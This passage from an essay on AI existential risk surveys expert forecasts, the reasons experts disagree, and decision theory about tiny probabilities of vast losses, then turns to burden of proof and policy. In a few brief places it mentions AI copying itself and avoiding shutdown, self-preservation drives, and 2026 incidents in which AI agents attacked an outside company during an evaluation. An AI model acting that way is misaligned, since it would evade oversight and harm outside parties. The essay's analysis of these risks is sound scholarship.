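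Participants then looked for events before 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The answer would either worry the sceptics or reassure the concerned, but averaged over both possibilities, participants expected it to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

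People who disagree this much about the probability may still agree about what to do. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die in the same way as they would to a 25% chance.

Podcast interviews show a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026, first posted in December 2025) used several language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. The study compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the root of each disagreement. About 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present facts and only 11% values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun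 expects AI to improve gradually enough for countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody could guarantee control over a system that keeps modifying itself.

Values made up a small share of the disagreements partly because the guests were discussing whether AI will kill everyone, and people rarely need to argue about whether that would be bad. Values would probably have mattered more if the guests had discussed whether to prevent a catastrophe before helping people whom AI harms now, or whether to rank these concerns at all. When Koçak and colleagues applied the same method to AI companions, values made up a third of the disagreements, although that sample was small.

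Experts may also disagree because they picture different things when they hear "AI". For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and received about 111 answers. Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool with no goals of its own that people could always turn off, or as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

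In Field's survey, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth of respondents must therefore have thought the risks overstated and still believed that researchers should be concerned about them.

Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the arguments. Among his respondents, 63% had at most heard of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down. People who knew the concept better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation). Some of it may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Each participant also read one of four short texts, including warnings by well-known authors, and none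 of the texts clearly changed people's views. This is evidence against ignorance as the main explanation for scepticism, though a few pages may be too little to change a specialist's mind. Because the response rate was only about 10%, the survey is better evidence of which beliefs go together than of how common they are.

### What AI researchers fear most

The survey that Alexander cited took place in 2023. About 2,800 of some 20,000 invited AI researchers took part, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them adopted the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts,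 which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, 5% in most cases and 10% in one. The result therefore didn't depend on the wording of a single question. This doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because all four versions asked people to estimate the probability of extinction or a similar outcome.

Few AI researchers raise existential risk when they choose the subject themselves. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 of them, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risks. The team sorted the answers by hand, and existential risk did not make the top ten. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the main coder describes the concerns as far more immediate and varied than stories of extinction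 suggest.

These surveys are consistent with each other, since a researcher might give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked only about each researcher's greatest worry, so the 3% doesn't measure how many take existential risk seriously. It does show that Hubinger's priorities were unusual among AI researchers, at least before the events of summer 2026. A critic can fairly cite it against the claim that the field as a whole puts extinction first.

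The newest estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its experts include computer scientists, people from industry, economists and staff of policy institutes, and 277 of them answered an earlier round, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They considered a world where AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and another where by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. The median expert's answers were:

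| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The panel gave a 10% chance that at least a tenth of humanity will die at some time this century if progress is rapid, whereas Hubinger was estimating the chance that everyone would die within ten years. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was nearly six times as likely to cause a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity as to cause extinction. If the same ratio held here, the panel's 10% would imply a chance of extinction just below 2%.

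An even broader definition of catastrophe produces more alarming headlines. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks in three rounds during late 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very costly series of cyberattacks would qualify without threatening humanity's survival. The study is more useful as evidence that experts see serious danger in many of the harms critics want discussed, as well as in dangerous new capabilities, than as an estimate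 of existential risk.

### How much is still speculative?

The evidence for rapid progress is strong. In METR's May 2026 result, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model roughly doubled the longest time horizon at 80% success and nearly reached the level the median expert expected for the end of the year.

Such progress is also getting harder to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build new tasks as models improve.

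AI capabilities have improved, but what that means is harder to establish. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily train models to do better. The speed-up may have been smaller elsewhere. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models without showing how much more capable one is than another. For example, a model with ten times the time horizon isn't necessarily ten times as useful, let alone ten times as dangerous.

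Carlsmith's six premises are a convenient way to see what this evidence supports. It bears most directly on the first, that people can build very capable AI that plans towards goals. The second, that they have strong incentives to build it, is also hard to doubt now. If both are certain and his other figures stay the same, his estimate rises from about 5% to

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

So someone who shared Carlsmith's outlook in 2021 could roughly double the estimate because of progress in capabilities, while someone who thought alignment would be easy could accept the same evidence and still give a very low number. But the speed of progress might also affect the later premises. Panellists who disagreed about the size of the risk agreed that faster progress increases it, because society has less time to adapt.

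Carlsmith's third and fourth premises concern how hard alignment is and whether misaligned systems will seek power in very damaging ways. In July 2026, AI agents attacked an outside company during an evaluation, which showed that capable systems can cause harm outside a test in ways their developers did not intend. But one incident can't show how hard the problem is to fix, especially if the developers were careless, and the harm was far below the trillion dollars of damage Carlsmith had in mind.

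No comparable evidence supports the fifth premise, that such behaviour grows until humanity permanently loses nearly all its power. People regained control after the incidents of 2026, which is mildly reassuring, but those systems were much weaker than those Carlsmith worries about. Whether people would regain control from a stronger system depends partly on how governments react to earlier warnings. The median panellist gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because the models were already public, but it showed that a government could act quickly against a particular system.

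No forecast or incident can establish the sixth premise, that losing power in this way would be an existential catastrophe, because that depends partly on what makes a future worth having. The expected-value argument for priority also assumes that more work on safety would reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost, which isn't on Carlsmith's list. Rapid progress makes such work look more urgent, because there may be less time to do it, but it doesn't show how much another million dollars would reduce the risk.

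## Should small or uncertain probabilities of vast losses guide action?

Even if forecasters agreed on the probability of an AI catastrophe and everyone accepted it, people would still need a rule for turning it into a decision. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which works well enough for a health agency choosing between vaccines and research. But philosophers have found cases in which following this rule looks foolish. Most combine a tiny probability with an enormous stake, as Bostrom did when he multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by one in a hundred million.

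### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Even 3↑↑↑3, a far smaller number, is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion threes. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But such a number can be written in a few symbols, so the number of threatened deaths can grow much faster than the threat loses plausibility, and the expected loss from refusing remains enormous. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that followed the rule of maximizing expected value literally, with no sense that anything had gone wrong. He would not pay, and said he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality.

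The mugger in Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) offers a reward instead. Pascal puts the chance that this man has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in his wallet is worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange, so Pascal's expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days,

and he hands over the wallet.

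Perhaps Pascal should have lowered his probability as the promise grew. He does this earlier in the story, when the mugger offers money and he puts the chance of getting 100 livres back at one in a thousand and the chance of getting 20,000 much lower. But when the mugger offers magic, Pascal gives every promise the same probability, so the mugger only has to pick a large enough number. If the probability always fell at least as fast as the promise grew, the mugger could never win. It is hard to see why it must, though, since someone with unlimited powers could presumably grant a quadrillion days as easily as a thousand.

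Another reply is that some unseen magician might equally well reward people for refusing, so the two possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel almost perfectly, because when the stakes are this large, a tiny difference between the two tiny probabilities is enough to determine what to do.

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

It would be easy to blame all this on expected value. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the trouble goes deeper. Someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten times as many years whose chance of working is 0.1% lower, and then keeps offering further swaps on the same terms:

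| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap looks worth making, but a person who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. There are only three ways to respond. The *reckless* accept that the last ticket is better than the first, and that a big enough prize can justify giving up any certain good for any chance, however small. The *timid* stop at some ticket, and must then say that no prize, however big, would make up for a further 0.1% drop in the chance of winning. Anyone who rejects both views has to say that each ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last is not better than the first. They must therefore give up transitivity, the principle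 that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Kosonen explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) that such preferences leave people open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together lead to a sure loss.

Timidity is harder to accept than it first seems. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer can adjust it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. That is plainly an improvement. Her next adjustment changes the numbers saved to 100,000 and 998, which is another improvement, and she continues in this way. After a thousand adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who is timid about saving lives may have to say that this machine is no better than the original, and therefore that at least one of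 the adjustments was not an improvement.

The most natural way to be timid is to hold that value has an upper limit. But if the world is already close to that limit, further improvements add almost no value. Helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty could then matter very little because many good things happened long ago in other galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas think all three options are hard to accept, but a critic who objects to expected value still has to choose one.

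### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Bradley Monton defends a form of timidity in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Besides the mugging, he appeals to the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2ⁿ if that takes *n* tosses. The chance of winning exactly $2ⁿ is 1 in 2ⁿ, so each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected value, and the total is infinite. Someone who maximises expected winnings would therefore pay any price to play, although the chance of winning at least $1,000 is only about one in 500. Monton thinks it is a mistake to follow a rule that will very probably leave you destitute for no good reason.

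The idea of ignoring very small chances goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. Later in the century, the Comte de Buffon suggested ignoring chances below one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Nobody has found a principled threshold, but that isn't a decisive objection, since people manage with vague boundaries elsewhere.

A more damaging problem is that probabilities depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into a very large number of tiny chances, one for each way those years might go. Someone who ignored every tiny chance would ignore the ten years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore try a version in which people ignore only outcomes beyond some threshold at the best and worst ends. This avoids the problem of description, though it is still timid. In *A dilemma for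 Nicolausian discounting* (2023), Cibinel points out that in some lotteries every outcome is improbable and none should be ignored, so Monton needs a way to tell such lotteries from the mugger's offer. Cibinel argues that some ways of doing so bring back the choices Monton wanted to avoid.

### Letting tiny probabilities decide

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2022) accepts recklessness, which he calls fanaticism. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 either to a charity that will certainly use it to save one person from malaria, or to research on running minds on an exotic form of matter in the distant future. The research has perhaps a one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of success, but success would create infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the malaria charity, but he concludes that the research is the better option.

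He doesn't trust the intuition because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In another, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These examples are good evidence that people neglect risks they ought to consider, perhaps including a 1% risk from AI. They are weaker evidence that the intuition is wrong about a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰, because people who misjudge larger probabilities could still be right to ignore one that small.

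Wilkinson argues mainly that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. A person who rejects it may have to find out how well life went in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today, much as timid people have to consider distant galaxies. Or she may refuse to rank two options even though she knows she would rank them the same way whatever she learned about the past. Wilkinson doesn't assume expected value theory, so rejecting that theory doesn't answer his argument.

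The philosopher Christian Tarsney takes a position between Monton's and Wilkinson's. According to a forum summary of his Global Priorities Institute paper *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, he thinks that people who doubt fanaticism should prefer *permissivism* to rejecting it outright. On this view a person's preferences can be incomplete, so she need not rank the tiny chance either above or below the sure thing. Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), which treats decision theory as a tool that people did without for most of history and can set aside when huge values make it break. That is a reasonable attitude to Pascal's muggers, but it is less helpful to a foundation that has to decide whether AI safety is one of the cases in which the tool breaks, because decision theory doesn't include a way to tell.

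### How much is one safer century worth?

David Thorstad accepts expected value and grants the pessimists a high risk. He still denies, in *High risk, low reward*, that reducing the risk has astronomical value. He starts from a simple model that Toby Ord proposed. Each century of human life has the same value *v*, and in each century humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − *r*, the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

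*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20% a century, this is only 4*v*. At 0.1% it is 999*v*.

Now suppose people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it secures this century's value and the expected value of what follows, which together make *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

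*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

If the risk is 20% per century and people cut this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, they gain 0.1*v*. They would gain the same by cutting a 2% risk to 1.8%. A higher risk gives more reason to make this century safer, but it also shortens the future that a safer century would protect, and the two effects cancel. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only *v*.

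Bostrom's project reduced the risk by 10⁻⁸, and he assumed that a billion people would live in each century. If the risk stays at 20% a century, the project is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ ÷ 0.2 = 50 lives instead of a hundred million. That is fewer than the 80 lives it would save, in expectation, among the eight billion people alive now, because he assumed a smaller future population than today's.

Thorstad tries several assumptions that make the future more valuable. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5*v*. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gain is 4.5*v*. In the original model, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century from now on, which nobody knows how to do, gains five-ninths of *v*.

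The gain becomes very large only if the danger is about to pass. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century afterwards. Surviving this century then secures *v* + 999*v*, or 1,000*v*. Cutting the risk by a tenth raises the chance of survival by two percentage points, so the gain is 0.02 × 1,000*v* = 20*v*, which is 200 times as much as before. Here is how the gain depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe humanity becomes afterwards:

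| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 centuries | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8.3*v* | 82*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 27*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One is in danger only for a weekend, so it makes sense for them to spend a great deal on surviving it. The other is in danger all year and will almost certainly die, so it makes more sense for them to enjoy their remaining days.

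The far-future argument depends on what Thorstad, following Carl Sagan, calls a *time of perils*, a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. Sagan hoped that humanity's wisdom would catch up with its technology. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a several-hundredfold reduction in risk. Political unity, for instance, would make governments care about everyone's survival, but some already govern more than 5% of the world's population, so unity could increase their concern at most twentyfold.

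He takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while people who worry about AI and engineered viruses think it comes from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, and each country would rather let others pay for safety.

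Thorstad sets aside Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence might end the time of perils by managing every other risk, though this is the argument that matters most for AI. Someone who believes it can justify the larger numbers in the table only by assuming that, once people have survived AI, the superintelligence will keep them safe for something like a thousand centuries. Nobody has evidence about whether it would.

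In an interview, *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad discusses three alleged errors in published calculations like Bostrom's. The first is ignoring background risk, the danger in later centuries that Thorstad's model includes. The second is confusing the risk in one period with the cumulative risk over the whole future. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would have to keep its risk below about two in a million per century. A project that makes only this century safer can't raise the chance of a billion-year future by one in a hundred million unless later centuries are already that safe. The third is that many of the calculations assume people will fill whatever room they have, although birth rates have fallen in most of the world and the population may shrink.

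The risk can still be important. If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.1*v* is worth a billion lives. Thorstad's argument counts against the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than anything else, but it does not weaken the argument based on people alive now.

### Estimates that rest on little evidence

Thorstad's *r* and *f* are guesses. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that donors shouldn't take such estimates at face value, even when they have no reason to suspect bias. In his view, they should start from what they know about similar projects and adjust for a new estimate only as far as it is reliable.

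Suppose a donor believes that projects of some kind save about one life per $10,000, with a standard deviation of one. A calculation for a new project gives 100 lives, with a standard error of ten. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its variance:

(1 × 1 + 100 × 0.01) ÷ (1 + 0.01) ≈ 2 lives.

The donor should therefore expect the project to save two lives, not 100. If the calculation gave 10,000 lives with a standard error of 1,000, she should expect barely more than one, because the estimate's reliability would have fallen faster than its size had grown. For the same reason, a mugger who promises more without offering better evidence should not persuade her.

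The discount in this example is large largely because the example assumes a bell curve, which makes a project that saves 100 lives practically impossible from the start. Yet the eradication of smallpox did vastly more good for its cost than a typical health programme, and a donor who expects a few projects to be that exceptional should discount the estimate much less. Karnofsky later helped found Open Philanthropy, which became a major funder of AI safety, so he evidently didn't think his argument ruled out funding such work.

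Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* offers a related reason for ignoring very small probabilities. Evidence is often too coarse to support them, and someone who can't tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion may sometimes be justified in treating the chance as zero. This is a better reason for Monton's proposal than the smallness of the probability alone. But the argument covers only probabilities that lack support, and lack of support alone doesn't justify treating an estimate of 10% as zero.

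### Not knowing which way an action will turn out

People may not know whether their efforts help or harm, which would be a worse problem than an unreliable estimate. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nearly everything people do affects who will be born and what those people do, so Lenman concludes that we have hardly any idea which actions have the best consequences overall.

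Hilary Greaves thinks many such cases are harmless. Helping someone across the road might lead to a tyrant's birth centuries later, but so might not helping. We have no reason to think either more likely, so the possibilities cancel out. In *Cluelessness* (2016) she is more troubled by cases with real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. AI safety is a good example. People worried about dangerous AI helped found both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Coxon now accuses the two companies of racing towards it. A grant for safety research might make a system easier to control, or it might speed up the race by making the system useful enough to sell.

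Andreas Mogensen, in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), considers a person in this position who has a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose her range allows that a grant might lower the risk of extinction by one in a million or raise it by one in ten million. On one plausible rule, she may rule out an option only if another has more expected value on every probability in the range. Neither making the grant nor refusing it is better on every probability, so she may do either. Mogensen finds that the same reasoning makes it hard to show that a donor must prefer preventing malaria to granting the wishes of sick children, since saving lives also has enormous and unknown long-term effects.

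Cluelessness is therefore a poor argument for working on present harms instead of AI risk, unless one gives special weight to the foreseeable effects on living people. Many people do, and de Beauvoir's view supports them. Researchers can also reduce cluelessness in particular cases. It is much harder to imagine how testing a model's defences against bioweapon requests could backfire than how making the model generally more obedient could.

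### Caution can favour extinction

Richard Pettigrew showed in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* that cautious people may have reason to hasten extinction rather than work harder to prevent it. He uses Lara Buchak's theory of risk, on which a person can reasonably give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a choice. A long future might be wonderful, but it might also contain misery on a vast scale, and for someone sufficiently averse to risk, avoiding the misery can matter more.

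For example, suppose a long future has a 65% chance of being worth +10 and a 35% chance of being worth −10, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of the long future is −10 + 0.65 × 20 = +3, so survival is better. In Buchak's theory one starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by some function of its probability. If a cautious person squares the probability, the long future is worth

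−10 + 0.65² × 20 = −1.55,

and extinction is better.

The example compares certain survival with certain extinction, but real efforts only shift the odds, so the answer also depends on how likely survival already is. With these numbers, someone who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of surviving should still want to raise that chance a little. The recommendation reverses only if the chance is below about 64%. The reversal also depends on a substantial chance of a terrible future and on counting the people who would live in it. Most readers will take Pettigrew's result as a reason to doubt one of the assumptions. He is arguing against longtermists who accept them and does not advocate extinction.

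Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, defends expected value by looking at many decisions together. Over a long series of choices, good and bad luck tend to even out, so all but the most risk-averse people would prefer that everyone consistently choose the option with the most expected value. This is convincing for a foundation that funds hundreds of separate health projects, but less so for extinction, because all safety projects depend on the same event, which can happen only once. Kosonen makes a similar point with a story in which Satan offers Pascal the same gamble 20 million times. Each offer has enormous expected value, but if Pascal accepts them all, he will almost certainly gain nothing, and everyone on Earth will be tortured for a billion years.

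### Is a 10% risk a tiny probability?

Researchers who work on existential risk often reply that these puzzles don't apply to their work because the probabilities involved aren't tiny. Hubinger's estimate is 10%, and many published estimates are at least 1%. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* criticizes the use of the term for anything with high stakes, whatever its probability. Wearing a seat belt isn't a case of Pascal's mugging, for example, even though it guards against an unlikely and severe loss.

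That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the danger as too improbable to consider. But a decision about what to do depends on the probability that a particular person's effort prevents a catastrophe, which is different from the probability that one occurs. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour's mugger asks for a pint in a pub and, without appealing to magic, points out that any everyday act has a tiny chance of affecting the whole future of humanity.

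The imaginary programme spends a billion dollars and lowers the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point, or one in 100,000. If it employs a thousand researchers who contribute equally, each has a one in a hundred million chance of preventing extinction. For a donor who gives $1,000, the chance is one in a hundred billion. These figures would be the same whether the initial risk was 10% or 50%.

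The Forum's entry compares work on existential risk to voting. A single vote hardly ever decides an election, yet voting can be sensible because the result affects millions of people. The comparison shows that acting on a small chance of making a difference isn't absurd in itself. However, voters know that officials will count their votes and that a vote for a candidate helps that candidate, while safety researchers can't be sure that their work will have any influence or that it will help.

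According to a forum summary of her Global Priorities Institute paper, Kosonen argues that ignoring small probabilities need not defeat longtermism. Even the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% chance of catastrophe is far above Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000. But if each person ignores their own tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe, nobody acts, and everyone may die in one that they could have prevented together. One solution is to consider what a whole group can achieve, but then the answer depends on who is included in the group. By Buffon's standard, the billion-dollar programme's chance of success is too small to count. A programme a hundred times larger, with a hundred times the effect, would easily meet the standard, although each dollar in it does the same amount of good.

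A better test is to see what happens to the donor's decision as the stakes grow. Her $1,000 would save about a third of a life if she gave it to the charities GiveWell recommends. If she gives it to the imaginary programme, the expected result depends on whom she counts and how safe she thinks later centuries will be:

| What she counts | Expected lives saved by $1,000 |
|---|---|
| The eight billion people alive now | 0.08 |
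| Ten billion lives a century, with a constant 20% risk | 0.5 |
| The same, with the risk falling to 0.1% after this century | 100 |
| Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives | 100,000 |

Her chance of making the difference is one in a hundred billion in every row. If she counts only the living, she should give to GiveWell's charities, and she doesn't need a view about tiny probabilities to reach that answer. On Thorstad's assumption of constant risk, the two options are close enough that a slightly different guess about the programme would change the result. In the last two rows the programme wins by a wide margin, but only because a vast stake makes up for a tiny chance. A donor who would refuse the mugger needs to explain why she wouldn't also refuse in those two cases.

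She can point to evidence that engineers have made other dangerous technologies safer, whereas there is no evidence that a mugger could deliver a quadrillion happy days. But this evidence supports her estimate of what her money can do, while the size of the stake still depends on assumptions about millions of centuries. A government is in a much easier position. If it could lower the risk by one percentage point with one law, it would have a one in a hundred chance of preventing extinction, and officials routinely take precautions against less likely dangers.

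## How to divide attention when the probabilities are disputed

If everyone agreed that a law would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the law would be easy to defend. But people disagree about the size of the risk, what any law would achieve, and who bears the *burden of proof*, meaning which side must justify its estimate before society acts or declines to act.

### Who has to prove what?

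In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the danger. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who compares emergency rooms with courts. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is far worse than wasting an hour. Courts let some guilty people go free, because convicting the innocent is worse.

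Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused elastic seals in the booster rockets to fail. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, the company that supplied the boosters, had warned of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. The engineers the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about one in 100.

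Because AI might kill eight billion people rather than seven individuals, Price takes a stricter standard from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in ten million has a serious accident. He calls this a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. Even at that level, the expected number of deaths from extinction would be 800.

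The comparison with *Challenger* slightly flatters people who warn about AI. Boisjoly could point to a particular part and a weather forecast, and people remember his warning because it was right. Price acknowledges that the engineers' expertise was unusually clear, whereas leading AI researchers disagree with one another. The aviation figure raises another difficulty because it is a standard for flying an aircraft, not for deciding whether to inspect one. Nobody could now show that a superintelligence would meet that standard, so a government that required such proof before one could be built would in effect ban it.

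In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so the burden of proof is on anyone who wants a ban. The state owes an explanation to the people its restrictions harm, especially when some are harmed much more than others. A government that banned companies from publishing powerful models for anyone to download, for example, would have to explain to the people who wanted to use them why a speculative danger justified the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to researchers studying the probability of extinction, or to companies using such forecasts in their own decisions.

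This principle can also count in favour of restrictions. A company that builds superintelligence in the belief that it will be safe puts other people at risk, and they can reasonably reject that belief. Jonas's rule against staking what belongs to others rests on a similar thought. A city may order a fireworks factory to move away from houses without proving that it will explode, but the city can point to explosions at other factories. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has comparable evidence about superintelligence.

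### Studying a risk and restricting a technology

Price and Narayanan and Kapoor can both be right, because studying a risk costs much less than restricting a technology. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States could spend $1 billion on research or impose a restriction that costs its economy $300 billion, about 1% of GDP. Each would remove a tenth of the risk that everyone dies. At the official value of $10 million a life, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 × 10¹⁵, so a measure is worth its cost if the risk is higher than

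cost ÷ (0.1 × 3.4 × 10¹⁵).

This threshold is about one in 340,000 for the research and one in 1,100 for the restriction. A government that thought the risk might be one in 10,000 should fund the research but not restrict the companies. As Price says, the size of the possible disaster lowers the threshold for both measures, but the threshold for the restriction is still about 300 times as high.

Douglas's examples fit this division well. Researchers who study a danger are like doctors who examine a patient on slight suspicion, while a government that bans a technology is more like a court passing sentence. A government might also take intermediate steps, such as delaying a model's release for a few weeks on evidence too weak for a ban, just as police may hold a suspect briefly on less evidence than a conviction requires. The comparison with courts is imperfect, however. A court can demand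 proof beyond reasonable doubt because freeing a thief does limited harm, but a government that waited for such proof about extinction might never get the chance to act.

A government studying the risk may have to force a company to grant access to an unreleased model to find out what the model can do. Forced access is still a far smaller burden on the company than being stopped from building the model, so it should require less evidence.

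Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". A reader of their essay replied that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. That seems right, since a low estimate is as doubtful as a high one. Doing nothing is also a choice, and Price points out that people who must choose have to use rough judgements because they have nothing better.

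The harms of restricting AI are uncertain too. A limit might delay medicines that would have saved millions of lives, or merely move the work to another country, where it could be more dangerous. Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a better reason to adopt measures that a government can easily reverse and that help people learn more about the risk. It is a poor reason either to build freely or to stop altogether.

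### Bengio's replies to the sceptics

Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) answers 13 arguments for not worrying, or not acting. His general reply, which is close to Price's, is that nobody knows how to make a smarter-than-human AI behave as its developers intend, and that the stakes are so high that he wants very strong evidence before concluding that all is well.

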